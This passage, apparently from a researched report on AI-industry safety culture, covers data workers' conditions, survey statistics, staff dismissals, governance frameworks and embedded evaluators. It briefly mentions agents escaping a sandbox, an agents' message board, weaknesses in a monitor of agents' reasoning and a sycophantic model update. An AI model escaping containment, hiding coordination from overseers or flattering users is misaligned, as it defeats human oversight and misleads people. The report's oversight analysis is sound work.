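A company that disclaims responsibility for working conditions may also stop hearing about them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers probably withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons, and may not know when they have created one. In the example, the nurse knows that the rule is dangerous and the developer knows what the model is for, but neither knows both.

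### Why workers keep quiet

**Secrecy.** Katya did not know who the developer was, so she could not have contacted it even if she had found a serious fault. In Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a GlobalLogic rater similarly said that the raters did not know who used their work or why. A confidentiality agreement can also stop a worker from asking an outsider whether a worry is reasonable.

Developers do have sensitive information to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compete with one another but all depended on Mercor, as several rivals did on Irregular. In spring 2026, Mercor disclosed that hackers had breached its systems in an attack linked to the open-source project LiteLLM. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* argues that the theft very likely exposed sensitive material from Mercor's clients. Meta paused its work with the company.

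Secrecy between the client and the workers didn't prevent the theft. A supplier could keep the client's name secret and still tell workers the purpose of a project, which is usually what they need to recognise a bad rule.

GlobalLogic's raters published a letter in April 2025 asking for fairer pay and more secure jobs. That August, more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in at least two rounds, according to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. The timing does not prove that anyone was punishing the letter's supporters, but colleagues who kept their jobs may have thought so, and that could be enough to stop them from speaking up.

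Projects at Mercor can end within days, and most of the workers in ifeng's report used false names because they feared retaliation. Data workers depend on a supplier that wants to satisfy its client, as did the outsourced red teamers whose boss wanted the defenders to win.

By late April 2026, workers had brought at least seven class actions against Mercor over the data breach. *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the workers allege the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. They also accuse Mercor of sharing data from its monitoring of workers with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative, and said it would answer them in court.

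Scale AI, another large supplier, faces similar complaints in Europe. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, the platform through which Scale hires freelancers. The complaints challenge Scale's screen monitoring and identity checks, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses these practices and that workers agree to them. No regulator has found that Scale broke the law.

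Suppliers have reason to monitor people who work from home, because some will cheat or hand the work to somebody else. But screenshots can show that a rater spent 15 minutes on a 10-minute task without showing that she spent five of them trying to understand the rule. If she expects her supplier to count those minutes against her, she has a reason to stop trying to understand it.

**Disturbing material.** In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Casilli (2025), whom it quoted, reprints the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One of the workers, Rachael Sawyer, took what she thought was a writing job but ended up rating Gemini's output, which sometimes included violent and sexual text. According to Briefly's *How thousands of overworked, underpaid humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, she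 had no warning and signed no consent form. She had about ten minutes for each task and no mental health support from her employer.

Distress and hurry could both keep workers from reporting problems. Someone who wants to get an upsetting text off her screen may label it and move on without mentioning that the model should never have produced it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens at GlobalLogic.

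### Why developers outsource the work

Despite these problems, few developers could do all this work themselves. Mercor claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its workers include doctors, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* (Kommersant). A developer may need a tax lawyer for three weeks and a pediatrician for two, which makes permanent jobs impractical.

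Demand for specialists has grown because some skills are hard to check automatically. A computer can easily test whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. Developers therefore pay professionals to write down what good work looks like in their fields.

Outside workers also know about users a developer's staff may never meet. Katya's second project seemed to involve many people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English with a chatbot. At IBM, the outsourced group produced about 5,000 conversations, compared with the in-house group's 1,500, and asked more varied questions. Rosenthal and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialists and ordinary raters disagreed about which content was safe, partly because the ordinary raters had different cultural backgrounds. A supplier that rewards agreement may remove the variety its client is paying for.

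IBM's solution was to have the outsourced group write conversations and the in-house group review them. This keeps the advantages of a large workforce, but reviewers need to give the writers reasons for their decisions. They also need to notice when many workers make the same mistake, because a shared mistake is more likely to come from the instructions than from laziness.

### Do bad conditions make models less safe?

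The evidence about working conditions is fairly good. In interviews, GlobalLogic's raters repeatedly mention time pressure and changing instructions. Appen and Accenture workers who rated Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, for as little as $14 an hour had already told Bloomberg that their work was hectic, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes unclear performance measures, inadequate training and a lack of mental health protection among American data workers. AWU-CWA is a union that campaigns for these workers, and the Guardian's ten interviewees may be unhappier than their colleagues. Still, workers at several suppliers have described similar problems to different investigators.

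There is much less evidence about model safety. Rosenthal and colleagues measured the quality of test conversations and did not study harm to users. Some developers interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues reported harm, but from smaller and more specialised systems. None of these studies shows that a large chatbot gave a dangerous answer because a data worker could not report a concern.

The effect may be limited, because a developer can compare suppliers, train on other data and test the model again before release. Raters' mistakes also matter less for some tasks than for others, as a rule change at GlobalLogic shows. Raters had been allowed to skip Gemini's answers on subjects they didn't know, but under the new rule they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise. Android Authority reports that Google defended the practice by saying it wants feedback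 on a wide range of factors. A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about a rare disease is clearly written, but her score may enter the training data as a judgement of the whole answer while her note stays with the supplier.

Ordinary users' ratings biased the model in the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Paid raters who all misread the same rule could bias a model in much the same way, which is a reason for more concern. It is unknown whether this has happened in any released model, and outsiders are unlikely to find out while developers keep their guidelines and suppliers secret.

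A developer could test whether data workers' objections reach its researchers by putting an obviously contradictory rule into a small batch of paid work that it never intends to use. It would then record how many workers object, how many objections the supplier forwards and how long the first one takes to reach a researcher. If 200 people complete the batch and no question comes back, the developer cannot treat a lack of questions from its data workers as a sign that its real guidelines are clear.

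## How safety culture is measured, and whether staff speak up

Data workers and a developer's own employees may ask no questions because their guidelines are clear, or because they expect nothing good to come of asking. Safety-climate surveys are meant to distinguish between these reasons through direct questions. For example, staff might rate the statement "My manager would delay a release over a safety concern" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

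A company-wide average isn't much use. If a red team averages 2.5 and an equally large launch team averages 4.5, the company's average of 3.5 describes neither team and hides a gap across which warnings may not pass. To show that climate differs between teams, researchers need evidence that people within each team broadly agree and that the teams differ by more than chance would explain.

### Agreement within a team

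The usual measure of agreement is

r_wg = 1 − s² ÷ σ².

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, which is roughly their average squared distance from the team's mean. The other term, σ², is the variance the answers would have if people chose at random. On a five-point scale the random mean is 3 and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so σ² is 2. A team with a variance of 0.5 scores

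1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

A score of 1 means everybody gave the same answer, and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would show. Researchers often treat the mean as a shared view if the score is at least 0.7, but that threshold is only a convention.

The score can overstate agreement within a team, because people seldom answer at random. Suppose employees throughout the company avoid the bottom two answers out of caution and choose 3, 4 and 5 equally often. Then σ² is only about 0.67, and the same team scores about 0.25.

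A low agreement score is also worth investigating. A team split evenly between 1s and 5s has the same mean as a team in which everyone answers 3, but the first team may be split because the night shift has a different supervisor.

### Differences between teams

High agreement doesn't show that teams differ, since every team in the company might agree on the same answer. For that, researchers calculate the share of the variance that lies between teams:

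ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW).

The number of people in each team is k. MSW, the mean square within teams, measures how far individuals are from their own team's mean. MSB, the mean square between teams, measures how far the teams' means are from the overall mean, multiplied by k. If the teams don't really differ, MSB and MSW come out about equal and the result is close to zero. With an MSB of 4, an MSW of 1 and ten people in each team, it is

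(4 − 1) ÷ (4 + 9 × 1) = 3 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.23.

About 23% of the variance is therefore between teams, which is fairly high for a survey of this kind, and the rest is within teams. One person's answer would still be a poor guide to her team, but averaging ten answers removes much of the personal variation. The reliability of the team means is (MSB − MSW) ÷ MSB, which is 0.75 here.

Neither formula can correct for people who don't answer. If seven members of a ten-person team answer 4 and the other three, who would have answered 1, ignore the survey, the results show perfect agreement and a mean of 4 instead of 3.1. A survey of employees also leaves out contractors, who may have the most to fear from speaking up.

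### Do the answers predict accidents?

The best evidence comes from other industries. *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), found that safety climate had a correlation of about −0.39 with accidents and injuries when measured for a whole group, but only about −0.14 when measured as individuals' own perceptions. This supports measuring safety climate by team, although even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation in accidents.

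An accident can also change survey answers. After a colleague loses a finger, people may think less of their managers' commitment to safety, so a poor result that month does not necessarily mean the safety climate was poor before the injury. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that an organisation's safety climate correlated slightly more strongly with past injuries (about −0.29) than with later ones (about −0.24). Among the things such surveys measure, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most consistently.

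It's uncertain how well these results carry over to AI. Factory workers who answer a safety survey are often the people who would get hurt, so they have reason to notice danger. At an AI company, most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so staff could feel safe while building something hazardous. Severe accidents are also too rare to compare with survey scores team by team. A developer could instead compare the scores with reporting delays, such as the number of days between someone first noticing a fault and someone with the power to stop work hearing about it.

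Software companies have a survey closer to their own work. Google's DORA programme turned Westrum's types into statements such as "Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures". Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and DORA averages the ratings. It has found that teams with more generative scores also tend to report better software delivery. But the same people usually rate both culture and performance, so a respondent's general optimism may raise both scores. DORA's industry surveys also question individuals at many companies, so they don't show whether members of the same team agree. A company could check this by giving the same questions to every member of its research, red and launch teams.

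### Letters and ratings

Outsiders usually have cruder evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that grades developers. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade, and OpenAI a C. The graders worked mainly from published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the index is better evidence of a company's policies than of what happens when junior staff disagree with executives.

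Staff letters show what some employees believe. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked AI companies to allow open criticism and not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns. In July 2026, far more signed a letter asking the American government to slow, or "pace", AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of employees at the leading developers, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or not seen the letter, and the industry-wide total doesn't show which teams were most worried.

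The most detailed evidence comes from people who have left. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered the departure of Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who complained specifically about its safety culture. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no specific reason for leaving, so his letter offers little guidance on what Anthropic should change.

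### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson was much more specific in his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, which The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches.

Robinson describes OpenAI as a company of "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He thinks its staff succeeded through extreme confidence and assume they can solve problems as they arise, an approach he says guarantees periodic failures. But he also wrote that his former colleagues are smart, work hard and try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that he called incidents such as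 the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry".

His claim about hiring is the easiest to check. In three and a half years at OpenAI, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation or nuclear reactor safety. Such a person may have worked in a part of the company he didn't know, but he wrote the safety reports, so he ought to have heard of anyone with that background.

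Robinson wants AI companies to hire from those fields and to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. NASA's history suggests that hiring experts may not be enough, because the agency had plenty of aerospace safety specialists when it lost both shuttles. New experts would also need the authority to delay work, or they might be like the NASA safety representatives who sat passively through the meetings about Columbia's foam.

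He also wants new science before companies build much more capable models. He said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that alignment is a science problem because nobody yet knows how to solve it. A reactor engineer can't supply that science, but she could insist that a company plan for its sandbox failing, which doesn't require anyone to understand why a model might try to leave.

OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and its improved monitoring during training. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for this reply, because OpenAI acted before any customer had used the model. But its pauses in August and September followed failures, which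 is the pattern Robinson criticises. The reply also doesn't address his point about hiring.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left the company in July (ifeng, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信*, 2026), agreed with the essay's central point that professional safety engineering hadn't taken enough root in AI. He was less critical of the past than the essay's title suggests, saying that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents and that every organisation had to improve. Robinson also described the need as new.

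Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, disagrees with both men about the timing. He argues that companies should have prepared for today's models before building them, and that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for systems smarter than people. OpenAI's launch history gives some support to his view on timing, since the Bing trial in India and the sycophantic GPT-4o update both got past the company's reviews long before 2026.

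Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's technical staff more conscious of their responsibility than OpenAI's, and he credits Anthropic with working hard on its culture. But he has recently met other staff there who expect to muddle through because they think Anthropic is better run than its rivals. As far as he knows, neither Anthropic nor Google hires the kind of safety expert that Robinson said OpenAI lacked.

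This comparison is useful because Mowshowitz talks to people at several companies, but he doesn't say how many, and people who agree to speak to a critic of AI development are unlikely to be typical. A survey could test his remark about differences inside Anthropic by calculating an ICC(1). Two teams at Anthropic might differ more from each other than the average Anthropic team differs from the average OpenAI team.

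### Who leaves and who talks

People who publish their reasons for leaving are a biased sample. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think its safety culture is bad. Ten of them leave in a year, and five explain why in public. Of the 900 who are satisfied, 27 leave for ordinary reasons and one writes about it. Five of the six public accounts (83%) would be critical of the safety culture, although only 10% of staff thought it was bad at the start of the year.

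Those who stay are a biased sample too. They may like the company more, need the salary, or own shares that would lose value if the public became alarmed. When critics leave, the next survey's average also rises, even if nothing at the company has improved.

After Robinson's essay, some readers argued that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold, ifeng reports. Disclosure would be reasonable, since an employee who has sold her shares can be honest without losing money, while one who has kept them loses money if her criticism does damage. But it wouldn't show whether Robinson ever worked with an aviation engineer.

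Achiam remembers Robinson as sober and productive, with no fixed opinions about existential risk when he arrived, which makes simple bias less likely. Robinson's job also put him close to the launches he describes, though it may have given him a worse view of research teams with no release date. His account is strong evidence that work around launches was rushed, but weaker evidence about the rest of OpenAI. A company could get better evidence by asking everyone who leaves the same questions, including people who leave quietly, and comparing their answers with those of colleagues who stayed.

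### Fear and futility

Amy Edmondson, who ran the hospital study that Westrum relied on, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. Teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, for instance by seeking feedback and discussing errors. Psychological safety differs from safety climate, though the two are easily confused, because a team can be comfortable arguing with its manager and still give little thought to accidents.

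Employees may stay silent out of fear, but also because they expect that speaking up will change nothing. Thiokol's engineers may have been afraid to contradict their managers at the end of the Challenger teleconference, but they had also just watched those managers overrule them. Robinson's account is closer to futility than to fear. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

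The two reasons call for different remedies. Protection from retaliation helps someone who is afraid, but it won't persuade someone who has filed four reports and heard nothing back. She needs to see that someone acted on a report, or at least be told why no one did.

### Reviews without blame

Software companies try to reduce fear with blameless postmortems, which are reviews that look for the conditions that made a mistake possible rather than for someone to blame. Google's *Postmortem Culture* explains that if a review names and shames engineers, they become wary of risk and may hide facts that others need to prevent a repeat.

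In Google's example, staff were retiring one rack of machines when the automatic process failed partway, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and the software treated an empty list as no limit. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Google spent several weeks adding checks, whereas a review that blamed the person who reran the process would have left the fault in the software. When a similar incident happened three years later, those changes greatly reduced the damage.

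Google recommends writing a review while memories are fresh and sharing it with the whole company. Google gives each repair an owner, a priority and a verifiable result. It also warns against rewarding people only for writing reviews, because they may then leave the repairs unfinished.

In a study described in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, a researcher spent three months watching 12 engineers from one company's development, operations and security teams. All three teams used the same incident reports, but for different work. Operations staff looked for trends and updated their instructions, developers looked for causes and planned new features, and security staff decided what to protect next. Wide sharing matters because a report written for only one of these teams would have left out things the others needed.

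The reports also revealed gaps in communication. A customer-support team in another state had been handling many security problems with no way to contact the security engineers, and an incident eventually followed. The review led the company to put the two groups in regular contact. The researcher chose a high-performing company, so reviews elsewhere probably achieve less. In a wider survey, 91% of respondents saw recording repairs as the main purpose of a review, but a company can complete a list of repairs without discovering that two teams can't reach each other.

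OpenAI could have reviewed the May 2026 sighting without blaming anyone. If it had sent the review to on-call and security staff, the people who responded in June and July could have known about the agents' message board.

Blamelessness has a drawback when somebody ignored a warning. Google gives the example of a vice-president who asks why nobody listened to the person who must have known, and suggests asking instead what warning signs there were and why people might have dismissed them. That wording will probably get more honest answers. But some decisions belong to one person, as when Reinartz chose not to tell Aldrich about the engineers' objections, and a review that leaves this out will be incomplete. Reason's "just culture" accepts honest mistakes but still holds people responsible for reckless conduct. Under this approach, reviewers can record who made a decision without treating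 it as misconduct.

### Confidentiality rules

Signers of the June 2024 letter said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. A few weeks earlier, Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing an aggressive non-disparagement agreement and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it from recent exit documents.

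That agreement restricted criticism, which is hard to defend on security grounds. Rules about sensitive information are much easier to justify. A report on how agents escaped a sandbox may contain working credentials or describe an unfixed flaw. But an outside investigator often needs the same material, so an employee who helps has to judge every day what the investigator may see.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

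On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work that involved an outside evaluator. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment. They published their own accounts a week later.

| Researcher | Relevant work | The researcher's account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing |
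| Balesni | The same investigation, and work with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | OpenAI said he talked too much to outside safety groups; he denies sharing its intellectual property |
| Wang | Coined the term "pacing" for a slowdown that lets safety catch up | OpenAI objected that she had opened an executive's email; she says she had old access that IT had failed to remove |

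Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason OpenAI dismissed him was his warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three dismissed researchers said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that they denied leaking a story about new models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. It also reports that Wang says she told an executive about the email.

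OpenAI says an investigation confirmed that the three fired employees had broken clear policies, and that its decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports that the BBC also understood that safety concerns were not the reason.

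The public evidence can't settle the dispute. All three had spoken openly about AI's dangers in the weeks before, so retaliation is conceivable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad to be allowed to say so. But many other employees in the industry had signed the pacing letter, so outspokenness alone doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these three. They were also unusually close to outside investigators, which fits both accounts because it gave them more chances to break an information rule and made them more inconvenient to a company that wanted to say less.

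Achiam, who doesn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they like, said everything depended on what kind of information the researchers had mishandled. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish this information, but it could let an independent lawyer read the investigation file and state whether the violations were serious and whether the company had treated similar cases the same way.

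Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they can affect the colleagues who remain. If cautious staff don't know which act got Korbak dismissed, they may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether. The three researchers therefore asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. A useful rule would list what staff may share with a named evaluator and give them a contact who answers questions in writing the same day.

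They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and Korbak and Balesni feared that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. METR was among the firms that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, so that fear has not come true. A research leader had told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it meant it, so the November agreements are better evidence than the memo.

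Those agreements make staff candour more important, because an embedded evaluator can read files without help but will often need an employee to tell her which ones matter. OpenAI could ask its safety teams every few months whether they feel able to give an evaluator an unwelcome answer, and publish the results for each team large enough to protect anonymity. A drop in the number of concerns staff raise would be harder to interpret than these results, because a safety team may be reporting fewer of the concerns it has, like the most hierarchical units in the hospitals Edmondson studied.

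## Who answers for safety: roles, contracts, audits and law

An employee who decides to raise a concern still has to reach someone whose job is to act on it. Many banks and airlines assign that job through the "three lines of defence" model, which separates the people who take a risk from those who oversee it and those who audit both. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how AI companies could use the model. At the time, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs seemed to have adopted it.

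### Owners, overseers and auditors

| Line | Job | Units in an AI company | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Builds the product and manages its risks | Research, product development | The executive in charge of research or products |
| Second | Advises the first line and challenges its decisions | Risk management, legal and compliance | A chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board |
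| Third | Checks whether the other two do their jobs | Internal audit | The board's audit committee |

Safety evaluators don't appear in the table. Schuett advised companies against giving second-line duties to their technical safety and policy teams, because those teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk. That advice looks dated, because OpenAI's evaluators now supply the evidence its Safety Advisory Group uses to make recommendations, and a legal department couldn't do that work.

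A red team's place in the lines of defense depends on who commissions it. Microsoft's red team reports faults to product teams, so it belongs to the second line. Schuett suggests that auditors could also hire a red team to look for risks that everyone else has missed. That team might run the same attacks as Microsoft's, but the board would get the results from its own auditors.

Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need another source, such as an internal auditor. OpenAI's directors learned from an employee in a hallway that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. An internal auditor might have found the test by comparing the models in use with the safety board's list of approvals.

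Contractors fit Schuett's model badly. A data supplier does first-line work, since its labels shape the AI model, but it doesn't manage the resulting risk and may not know whose AI model it is shaping. The testing firm Irregular was supposed to help developers find risks, but it also ran the network through which their models reached real companies. This created a risk that none of its customers was checking. Schuett's model includes outside auditors who report to the board, but a testing firm may report to the same team that wants to launch the product. A company could reduce the problem by making one employee responsible for each supplier's work and having internal audit inspect some of the suppliers every year.

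The model can also fail inside a company. Overseers may be too close to the people who make the money, or know too little to challenge them. They may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department responded to a bad stress test by changing the assumptions. Extra lines can also create false confidence, and Schuett quotes two other researchers' remark that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

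OpenAI has several bodies that might receive a warning. The three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An employee with a less public complaint might not know which of them could act on it.

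### Who can stop a model

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, though the board can reverse it. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release.

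The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An officer can have full authority to stop a model without any rule for when to do so.

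Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan when a model reaches a warning level. Committees are harder for one executive to pressure than an individual decision-maker, but they also make it harder to establish afterwards who made a decision.

These powers apply mainly to large decisions such as launches. Somebody at OpenAI clearly could stop GPT-6.1 Astra, though the company hasn't said who. In the Hugging Face case, the most important decision in June was the on-call staff's advice that a test could continue. The chief executive's power to stop work didn't help because nobody had asked him to use it. Contractors are even further from anyone with that power, and usually have to persuade whoever manages the contract before anyone with authority hears their concern.

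### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the framework didn't mention to 100% for one it met to the highest standard. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, which cover matters such as who decides, who audits and what the board sees. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

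Anthropic scored highest on governance, at 49%, followed by G42, an Abu Dhabi company, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, and the median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting their rivals' practices.

The largest gaps concerned independent oversight. Only Anthropic described in detail a position like a chief risk officer, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say.

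The scores measure documents, so a careful company with a short framework can do badly. The Future of Life Institute's index, which uses a wider range of evidence, rated Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead overall. A company can also fail to follow its own framework. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model's tests. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework. They disclose this, but it is a reason for caution about G42's second place. Anthropic's score is also out of date because the company has since replaced the version of its framework that was scored.

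Legal liability may discourage clearer promises. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company's lawyers may prefer vague commitments, even though Stelling and colleagues gave more credit for firm ones.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Schuett thought external audits had three disadvantages: outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and an audit covers only one point in time. Embedded evaluators are meant to overcome all three by working inside the company.

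On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers give third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models' alignment, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord didn't specify how the reviews should work.

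Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They were already partners through a joint business group that Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

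On the day Anthropic announced its choice, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that an evaluator should meet three:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
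- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly. This doesn't by itself breach the third condition, but Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

Accenture's experience with business customers may help it notice how a model fails in ordinary use. Experts with no ties to the industry are also hard to find, because few people understand the most advanced models well enough to audit them, and many of those have worked with the companies that build them. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

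#### Access and the right to publish

The strongest reason to accept some of these compromises is that evaluators with deep access find faults. For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI. The two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They probably could not have found these weaknesses by sending questions to a finished product.

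OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The pilot therefore worked well as advice to OpenAI but much less well as a way for outsiders to hold it accountable.

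Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But in early October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. If that exception covers Faculty, the first embedded evaluator, Faculty will need approval from Anthropic, its client, to publish.

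Developers have secrets to protect, and an evaluator could pass them to a competitor. One proposed safeguard was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but an engineer is less likely to criticise a launch to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood needed access from OpenAI, though not its money. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Reuters reports that this concern shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

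OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire fall short of Altman's promise. thezvi notes that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a second-line adviser's than an auditor's. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is closer to an audit, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

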